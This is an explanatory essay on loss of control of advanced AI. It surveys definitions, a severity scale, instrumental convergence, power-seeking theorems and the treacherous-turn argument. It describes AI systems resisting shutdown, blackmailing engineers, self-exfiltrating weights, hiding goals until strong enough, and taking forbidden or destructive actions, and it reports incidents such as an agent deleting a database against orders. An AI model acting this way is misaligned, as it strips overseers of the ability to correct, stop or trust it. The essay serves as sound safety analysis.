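# Harmless, helpful or hostile: what an uncontrolled advanced AI might do

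## What counts as an uncontrolled AI, and how outcomes are classified

An uncontrolled AI is a system that acts outside the direction of its developer, its user or anyone else. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces concern about such systems back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener took it up in the twentieth century. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 issued a declaration that listed problems of control among the risks of the most advanced systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to the Hindustan Times.

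Experts disagree about what an uncontrolled AI would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the Bletchley summit, records that some researchers find human extinction plausible. Others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Milder possibilities get less attention. An uncontrolled AI might do nothing, or do something useful that nobody requested. Aims and effects need separate names because a government would see an uncontrolled AI's effects well before it understood its aims, and because an AI with no ill intent can do great harm.

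### What a loose agent can do

Most of the concern is about AI agents, which take actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or email. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent can also buy the ticket. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals using the tools available to it. Some agents already run whole computers and manage other agents. What an uncontrolled agent could do depends on its goals, its capabilities and its access to the world.

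A "goal" here is whatever a system's behaviour steadily tends towards, whether or not the system is conscious. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI pursues and those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Or a system may draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent harmed nobody, so a misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. A person can also deliberately release an AI from human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should control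 AI less.

What an uncontrolled AI could do is limited by its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues list several that matter, including carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring, copying itself to new machines, and situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. One form of situational awareness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change its behaviour and make the test unreliable. To stay out of control for long, a system would have to combine several of these abilities while people tried to stop it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no existing system could. In a laboratory, one model had copied code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers after researchers presented them as its own, but models still failed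 at mundane steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud computers. That judgement predates the July break-in and may already be out of date, but it does show that an escaped AI might be harmless simply because it is inept.

Access covers the computers, money and people that an agent can reach. An agent with a cloud account can start new machines, unlike a customer-service chatbot. Some agents are allowed to make payments or open accounts, and some write to thousands of people a day. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between the resources and opportunities in an agent's environment (its affordances) and what it is authorised to do with them (its permissions). This distinction matters more once nobody is in charge, because a permission that exists only as a written rule may no longer restrain the agent, while the lack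 of a network connection still does. Access to people is the hardest kind to restrict, because future systems might talk badly informed users into granting them other kinds of access, as Stix and colleagues warn.

### Four definitions of loss of control

Sources agree that loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but they disagree about how hard it must be to regain control and whether anyone must be harmed. A definition that requires harm excludes an escaped AI that does nothing or does good.

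*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, comes close to making harm part of the definition. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". An AI that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would not count, because it would have no significant consequences. The word "potentially" leaves room for a near miss, though hardly for an AI that does good. This definition is reasonable for emergency planning, since an event without consequences needs no crisis response. It is awkward for detection, which the study wants governments to base on a shared definition, because nobody may know in the first hours what the consequences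 will be. A statement that scientists and company staff signed in Shanghai in 2025, quoted by Stix and colleagues, also makes catastrophic risk part of the meaning of loss of control.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition does not require harm, so it would cover an idle AI that nobody could dislodge but not a destructive one that an engineer could switch off in a minute. The accompanying explanation, however, lists a "harmful propensity" among the conditions for loss of control and concentrates on severe cases. Gruetzemacher takes the definition to single out catastrophic and existential risks, which its wording does not support. He partly concedes this in a note, saying that irreversible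 loss of control need not end in catastrophe, though he expects the resulting futures to be poor.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and mentions neither damage nor permanence. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such small incidents, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category for effects on the whole European market that can spread through it. An uncontrolled but harmless AI would therefore meet the Code's definition but probably fall outside the risks that the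 Code regulates.

The United Nations panel's passages on agents and on security list loss of control as an alignment risk, alongside bias, deception and sycophancy (an AI's habit of flattering its users), but do not define it. The Hindustan Times paraphrases the panel's meaning as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A newspaper's paraphrase deserves only modest weight, but this one resembles the European wording and does not mention harm. The panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027, may give a firmer definition.

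RAND's definition is the only one of the four that includes bad consequences. The other three allow for harmless and helpful cases, but the documents they come from discuss almost only dangerous ones. The definitions' similarity is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

The sources also differ over gradual cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control to AI and AI actively undermining that control. Bengio and colleagues set aside the passive kind, which they treat as over-reliance. The term "uncontrolled AI" fits an agent that has escaped its operators' control better than an economy that nobody dares run without its AI systems.

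### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues place outcomes on a scale instead of using a single dividing line, as the definitions do. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for a cost estimate. Of those, four end in human extinction, two end in engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

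Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more and halting the process it has already begun. For both they used economic cost as a proxy, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

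A cost of one dollar scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. Every tenfold increase in cost adds a little under seven points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

Two thresholds divide the scale into three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that does limited damage and is easy to contain. It stays below about $1.4 billion (a score of 62), a line that Stix and colleagues adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats. The deleted database belongs here, and so does an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
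- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, though possible at a price. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The four extinction scenarios make up this group.

Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control proper, because every concrete scenario they found was more severe. With this distinction, policymakers can discuss an incident such as a ruined database without using terms meant for extinction.

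The plot is less informative than it looks. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that its units are arbitrary and that economic cost is an imperfect proxy. Money can be used to rank a blackout against a pandemic, but it is a poor fit for human extinction. Extinction may also be over-represented among the 12 because its cost is so easy to calculate. The chart doesn't show probabilities, so a cluster of points shows where writers have focused their attention, not where the danger lies. And because Stix and colleagues could rarely estimate persistence on its own, they gave each scenario the same dollar figure on both axes, so every point falls on a single diagonal and the second axis adds no information.

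That last shortcut matters for harmless cases. An AI that nobody can remove and that bothers nobody should appear as high persistence with low severity, but the method cannot produce that combination. Stix and colleagues also define persistence as the persistence of harm, so an AI that does no harm has no score, and they leave positive outcomes out of scope. These limits are fair for a study of threats, but they mean that the absence of harmless and helpful scenarios from the chart is no evidence that such outcomes are unlikely.

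### Aim and effect

Gruetzemacher comes closer to classifying loss of control by the AI's intent. He separates adversarial cases, where a system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, where control fails for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. He makes this distinction because the two call for different emergency measures. But a system can undermine control without working against people. For example, an agent might evade a shutdown to keep a flood-warning service running, which would count as adversarial under his definition even though its purpose is benign.

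A fuller classification asks separately what the AI aims at with regard to people and what its actions have done to them. The aim may have nothing to do with people, it may be benign, or it may be adverse. The effect may be negligible, beneficial or harmful on balance. That gives nine combinations, each with an invented example:

| Aim | No significant effect | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None towards people** | A coding agent on a forgotten server repeats a finished test for months. | An agent collecting computing power repairs security holes in the machines it occupies, and their owners are safer. | An agent collecting computing power overloads a hospital network, and surgeons postpone operations. |
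| **Benign** | An agent sends flood warnings to mailboxes that nobody reads. | An agent that has escaped its operator finds a fault in a dam's sensors and alerts the engineers, who fix it. | An agent convinced that a medicine is unsafe cancels every order for it, and patients who depend on it go without. |
| **Adverse** | An agent tries to blackmail the engineers who could shut it down, and a spam filter catches every message. | An agent that means to seize a power grid first makes the grid more reliable, to win its operators' trust. | An agent cuts off the phones and electricity of the staff trying to shut it down. |

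The left-hand column lists the harmless outcomes and the middle column lists the helpful ones. Harm from an adverse aim is a hostile outcome, whether the AI seeks the harm for its own sake or as a means to something else. Harm in the other two rows is by-product harm, which the AI causes while pursuing some other aim, without intending to injure anyone.

Harm is hostile if the agent's plan depends on it, and a by-product otherwise. The agent that overloads the hospital and the agent that cuts off the staff may both be seeking only computing power, but the first would do just as well if every operation went ahead, while the second can't succeed unless the staff are helpless. By this definition, the July break-in at Hugging Face was by-product harm, at least on OpenAI's account. The Hindustan Times quotes the company describing its agents' actions as unintended and a side effect of their attempts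 to solve a test.

People most easily overlook cases where an AI has a benign aim but a harmful effect. The agent in the medicine example has no bad goal to discover, so better intentions would not have helped the patients. It may be wrong about the drug, or right about the drug but wrong about what happens to patients without it, and nobody can overrule it. Better information or a working off switch might have prevented the harm.

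The bottom row has a different problem. Its first two cells describe an AI's effects so far, so an AI with an adverse aim can stay in them while it is failing or while being helpful serves its plan. An AI that improves a power grid in order to seize it later looks the same to the grid's operators as one that simply improves it.

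## Arguments that an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous

The best-known argument for danger is that a sufficiently capable AI would harm people even if its goal had nothing to do with them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out most of this argument between 2007 and 2014. They held that intelligence does not determine goals, and that most goals give an agent reason to survive, keep its goals and gather resources. A powerful agent acting on those reasons would come into conflict with people. Bostrom added that it might behave well until it was strong enough to win that conflict.

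### Intelligence does not fix goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is useful for something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because the skill that finds a cure for a disease could equally serve an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

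Bostrom rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and act on it. He allows that there may be moral facts, and even that they would move a fully rational agent. But he argues that an agent could plan superbly without whatever else moral understanding takes, and be no less powerful for lacking it. Or it might have a standing desire strong enough to override what it understood. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*, notes how far his answers to critics rely on final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Human goals are seldom either. Whether an AI's goals would be depends on how people build it, and can't be settled by defining intelligence.

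In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis in three steps. He argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and second that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. He then argues that the same holds for any superintelligence they build, directly or through other machines.

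The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and an argument for danger also needs a claim about what is likely. Engineers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Today's leading models learn from human writing and then from human ratings, and Bostrom himself lists competent design and inheritance from a human template as two ways to predict a machine's goals. Even if the thesis is true, every AI that anyone builds could still be benign. But it does mean that we can't count on a very intelligent machine being good just because it is intelligent.

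*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so they can shape a system's behaviour without being able to check which goals produced it. It compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more offspring, but it gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nutritious food until they invented junk food. The analogy is good evidence that training can produce goals developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence that those goals will be very different from the intended ones, since most people still feed themselves and many still want children.

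### The same means for most goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro asks his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to prevent anyone from switching it off if it could foresee that this would stop it playing. More computers would improve its game, so it would break into other machines, copy itself and take what it needed, with no built-in concern for who lost out. It would also guard its goal, because it would win fewer games of chess if someone reprogrammed it to play something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

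Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a useful aim without one, as people do when they file tax returns.

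Giving an AI a modest goal would not necessarily make it safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them, then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, because each check would make success very slightly more certain. He adds that the agent would continue only while no other available action scored better. If each check carried even a small penalty, the agent would eventually stop.

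Bostrom gives other exceptions that are easy to miss in popular versions of the argument. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. It might do without knowledge that takes too many resources, like the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after settling on a rock. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that face rivals of similar strength, may find expansion not worth the effort. So even on Bostrom's account, the thesis applies most strongly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and much less clearly to an agent that has just escaped onto a few rented servers.

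Omohundro gives a further reason to expect advanced AI to pursue its goals relentlessly. An AI that could modify itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Bostrom is not convinced that the incentive to remove inconsistencies is so general. He points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

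Philosophers have since challenged the thesis itself. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The usual argument is that an agent that drops a goal will not achieve it. They argue that once the agent has dropped the goal, the change no longer frustrates any goal it has, so it never neglects the means to a goal it holds at the time. A reader commenting on the paper objected that people will probably build AIs that each judge the future by its present values. Such an agent maximises E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)], where V₀ is the value it assigns now and sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, so it has reason to protect its goals. This objection supports only a weaker version of the original claim, though, because the tendency to protect goals would come from a particular design and not from rationality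 alone.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions a different part of the argument, the assumption that survival and resources "promote" most goals. Promoting a goal could mean raising the probability that the agent achieves it, or it could mean a looser kind of fit between means and end. Sharadin argues that neither meaning supports the conclusion that an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous. One might doubt the assumption because, for example, a second data centre does nothing for an agent whose goal is to send one email.

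### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so that a value near 1 describes a patient agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

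POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or an apple. The game's usual score doesn't count, so dying may earn a high reward. If the reward for each of the three endings is a random number between 0 and 1, dying is worth 1/2 on average. Going right is worth 2/3 on average, because Pac-Man can choose the better of two endings. With nine pieces of fruit to choose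 from, going right would be worth 9/10 on average.

To see which way an optimal agent goes, give the three endings the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

| Dead | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Death is best in two cases and survival in four, simply because there are more ways to survive than to die.

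Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Take an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Let x be a state in which it could stay forever, such as "switched off", and let C be all the other long-run outcomes within its reach, including at least one other state where it could stay. Let P(C) be the probability that some outcome in C is optimal when chance picks the reward function. Then

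P(C) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P({x})

The subscript "most" means that, across every possible way of shuffling which states get which rewards, at least as many of the resulting probability distributions favour C as favour x. If C contains two or more states where the agent could stay, the reverse statement is false, so there is a real bias towards C. Since an agent that has been switched off can't reach any other state, Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

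The result is easy to overinterpret, because "power" here means the agent's own range of options, which can grow without leaving anyone else worse off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when agents seeking this kind of power would disempower others. Their theory also predicts that an optimal robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because that would close off options.

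An agent's tendency to seek power also depends on its patience. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to favour the branch with few futures and the branch with many. The action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. In an environment they describe in an appendix, one action leads to a state with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal.

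The model differs even more from a trained system. The theorem covers optimal agents that see their whole environment, while training rarely produces optimal behaviour and trained systems can't see most of the world. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards during training modify a network but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward. Developers also try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them by shuffling. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. They also state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

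Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct variants that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2. They speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because part of a method's usefulness is that people can apply it to many tasks.

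This makes the theorem much more general, but it now also covers decision-makers with no drive to survive. For example, one that picks an ending at random survives two times out of three. Power-seeking is dangerous when the system persists despite resistance, and counting outcomes doesn't measure persistence.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach a similarly qualified conclusion. He works out which choices would be rational for an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards choices that open up more choices later and, as Bostrom expected, towards keeping one's desires. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases he does find only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

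MIRI has a reply to this kind of criticism, because its case does not rest on random goals. MIRI argues that long tasks keep running into obstacles, so an AI that reliably finishes them must get around obstacles. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever the opponent blocks a plan but always plays to win. This argument comes closer to explaining persistence, and it fits what companies are trying to build. Still, Stockfish has never resisted a user who closed the program, because it can only represent obstacles on the board. The worry applies to agents that can also represent the user.

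### People as obstacles, and people who depend on the same resources

If a capable agent seeks survival and resources, it could harm people because they stand in its way or because it uses up what they need to live.

People are obstacles because they can switch an AI off, change its goals or build a rival. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and which would treat a person blocking the way as it would treat a wall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that, to be sure nobody could switch it off, an AI would first have to stop depending on human labour and then take away people's ability to disable it. Killing everyone would be the most certain way to do so. Until robots could do the physical work, the AI would still need people, and it might pay them, influence their leaders or hack the systems they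 rely on. On this account, people would lose power before they were killed. The harm is hostile in the sense used earlier, because the AI's plan depends on people losing control.

An uncontrolled AI could harm people without any conflict, by taking resources they need. Land, water, air and sunlight are useful for many other things. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without thinking about it. It also argues that self-replicating machinery could, as a by-product, make the planet uninhabitable within months through waste products and heat.

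An AI would need far more power to harm people as a side effect of using resources than to harm people who are in its way. It would have to run industry on an enormous scale to ruin a climate or displace farming, and an agent on a few hundred servers uses only some electricity. But it might need only passwords to obstruct the few engineers trying to shut it down. If an uncontrolled AI of limited ability seriously harmed people for instrumental reasons, it would therefore more probably do so because they were in its way than as a side effect of using resources.

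The argument has a cautious version and a confident one. Bengio gives the cautious version in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. A computer with a human's ability to learn would then outdo people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far faster. Somebody could therefore build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own, and it could do catastrophic harm if its goals did not guarantee people's well-being. For example, an AI asked to fix the climate might release a deadly virus because people are the main obstacle. Bengio grants that such harm is not certain, but he argues that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, that a great difference in power would magnify a small misalignment, and that a few people might build a destructive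 AI on purpose. In 2025, he and his colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which people should establish that a step is safe before they take it if the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown.

MIRI makes the much stronger claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Some people object that nobody can know the details. MIRI replies that ignorance does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning number does not give a lottery ticket an even chance. It argues that most of the possible goals an AI could have would lead to bad outcomes.

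MIRI's conclusion holds only if the AI's goals are almost certain to be wrong, the AI is far more capable than everyone who might stop it, and there is no chance to correct it in time. Evidence against any one of these conditions would weaken MIRI's conclusion but leave most of Bengio's intact. The lottery comparison has the same weakness as the theorem, because it treats every possible goal as equally likely to result from training.

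Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AIs may seek some power but doubt that they must seek enough to destroy humanity. They point out that states also seek power, yet a state may stop short of destroying its competitors because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think states hold back because neither side can be sure of winning, and that a superintelligent AI might have no such doubt. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, which often pushes out native species when it competes with them for the same place. So the comparison with states is reassuring only if the AI places some value on people, or if people keep enough power to make an attack risky. Whether an AI that had won would spare people is a separate question.

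### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak may not show that it can be trusted later, because that behaviour may be a means to another goal. He imagines an agent whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with people because cooperation produces the most digits. If it expected to produce more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. The agent need not have deceived anyone or planned ahead, since the change would come from its circumstances and not from a new goal.

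The better-known version of this argument, in which the AI also hides its goals, is called the "treacherous turn", a name Bengio and colleagues trace to Bostrom's 2014 book. An agent that is weaker than the people around it, and whose goals they would object to, has a reason to hide those goals, because people would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. So it behaves as they wish until it can get its way without their consent. Bengio and colleagues think an AI would likewise keep a bargain with people only until it no longer needed the bargain.

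Good conduct from a weak AI can be poor evidence about how a strong one would behave. For example, an agent might improve a power grid in order to seize it. MIRI compares testing a weak AI to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A relevant test would have to give the AI a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can do safely.

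The argument assumes that the AI has goals beyond its present task, understands that people are watching, and can judge when it could win. It also assumes that the AI can keep up the pretense in every conversation, often across many copies at once. An AI that doesn't meet these conditions isn't hiding anything by behaving well, so its conduct is fair evidence of its present tendencies. That conduct doesn't show whether a more capable successor would share those tendencies, and MIRI's doubts are hardest to dismiss on this point.

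An AI would not go straight from being unable to deceive to deceiving perfectly. MIRI agrees that the first systems to try will be bad at it, but worries that observers will see their clumsiness and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Observers could as easily take it as a useful warning. A long series of increasingly capable models with no failed attempts at concealment ought to count somewhat against the theory. MIRI replies that developers who train away every visible sign of bad intent may be teaching their systems to hide it better. That may be so, but if both caught and uncaught deception are grounds for alarm, proponents of the argument need to name some other observation that would count against it.

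Bengio and colleagues point out that a dangerous AI that knew a new version was about to replace it might act early, even if its chances of success were doubtful, because it would otherwise lose its opportunity. Good behaviour under this pressure is therefore better evidence that an AI is safe than good behaviour in ordinary conditions. But the AI must believe the threat, and Bengio and colleagues want researchers to run experiments with convincing threats only with extreme care and in isolation.

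An agent that has escaped has shown that it will act without permission, but it may have as much reason as before to avoid attention. Its owners may not have noticed that it is gone, and any visible damage would prompt a search. An idle program on a rented server could therefore have nothing to do, have failed, or be waiting until it has more computers.

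## Arguments that it would be harmless or helpful

Some people think an escaped AI would be too aimless or too dependent to matter. An idle program on a rented server, for example, may have nothing left to do. Others imagine an AI powerful enough to do as it likes, and argue that it would spare people because it would give up almost nothing by doing so, because its developers trained it to be considerate, or because great intelligence brings moral insight.

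### Too little drive, too few means

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting less from AI than its admirers and critics do. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how much power people give a system than on how intelligent it is. They argue that an AI has to perform well on minor decisions before people let it make consequential ones, so a system that would follow instructions literally enough to turn a factory's surroundings into paperclips would fail at a simpler task first.

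They also expect society to have time to adapt. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products people build on it, and both from the slow process of early adoption and adaptation. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. The hospitals and power companies that would suffer most from a bad system are likely to be slow to adopt AI.

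This is a good argument about AI that people choose to adopt, but an escaped agent doesn't wait for a hospital to adopt it. It can use the hospital's existing network and any password it finds. Slow adoption still helps, because an agent can do less damage where staff can work without computers, but it doesn't slow the agent itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool or an easy one to control.

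Whether an escaped agent would keep acting depends on its goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why people expect advanced AI to have goals: goal-directed systems are worth more money, training may produce them by accident, and a system with loose goals may develop firmer ones. But these reasons don't show that an agent would have goals that outlast its job. An agent that books flights, for example, may have no reason to do anything after it buys the ticket.

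Events in 2026 have weakened this reassurance. According to OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to solve a test, so an assignment was enough to cause the break-in without any lasting ambition. An agent without lasting goals might therefore still cause trouble, though for a shorter time if its assignment ends.

The claim about means has held up better. An AI runs on computers that somebody owns, powers and pays for, and a large model needs expensive ones. People still make the chips and repair the cables. An agent that depends on all this has a reason not to wreck it, and its owners or whoever rents it the computers can cut it off if they notice it. Such an agent may still do harm, for example by stealing money to pay for its servers.

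An uncontrolled AI may also be too unreliable to last. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The gap matters most in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices a mistake, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real agents notice some mistakes and try again, so their chances are better than this. An unreliable agent could also still do harm by accident, for example by disrupting a hospital's network.

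So the idea that AI agents can't act where nobody invited them is out of date as of 2026, but the idea that they depend on people and break down easily is not. It would be risky to conclude more than that from one break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they found it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, had won their thesis new supporters, since one product update is little evidence of where AI is heading.

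### The low cost of sparing people

The previous argument would not apply to an AI that no longer depended on people. The case for hope would then be that people would barely be in its way.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would not spare Earth just because it holds so little of the universe's energy. The AI could mine asteroids and use Earth's resources too. He adds that if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze even if the AI left it alone, and that the AI would not want to leave people free to build a rival.

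Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of that gain would come from speed, since industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month. With so little to gain, Christiano argued, even a tiny preference for people's survival, or for their deaths, would matter more than the extra resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend more than that on many odd causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters.

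The argument also deals fairly well with Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, attacks the step from cheap to likely. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers this share of the sky:

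share = πr² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to keep Earth warm would give up that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not send you that amount just because he can afford it.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but a weak one to Christiano, whose argument starts from an AI that cares slightly. Arnault may have no interest in you, but he would presumably pay $77 for something he liked a little. The two sides disagree about whether an AI that had departed from its makers' intentions would care about people at all. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even a little is almost as hard as aligning it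 completely. Christiano thinks that minds form their preferences messily, and that it would be strange to be confident that none of an AI's preferences concerned the civilisation that built it.

A slight concern for people might also be too weak to save them. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would then count as much as losing eight million stars, so the AI wouldn't kill everyone to gain our solar system. But suppose that sparing people delayed it by a month, and that the delay lost it one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Even if it could still reach a billion other galaxies, the AI would accept killing everyone to avoid that loss. Its slight concern would save people only if the last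 galaxy were worth much less to it than the first. Human wants mostly diminish in this way, but nobody knows whether an AI's would.

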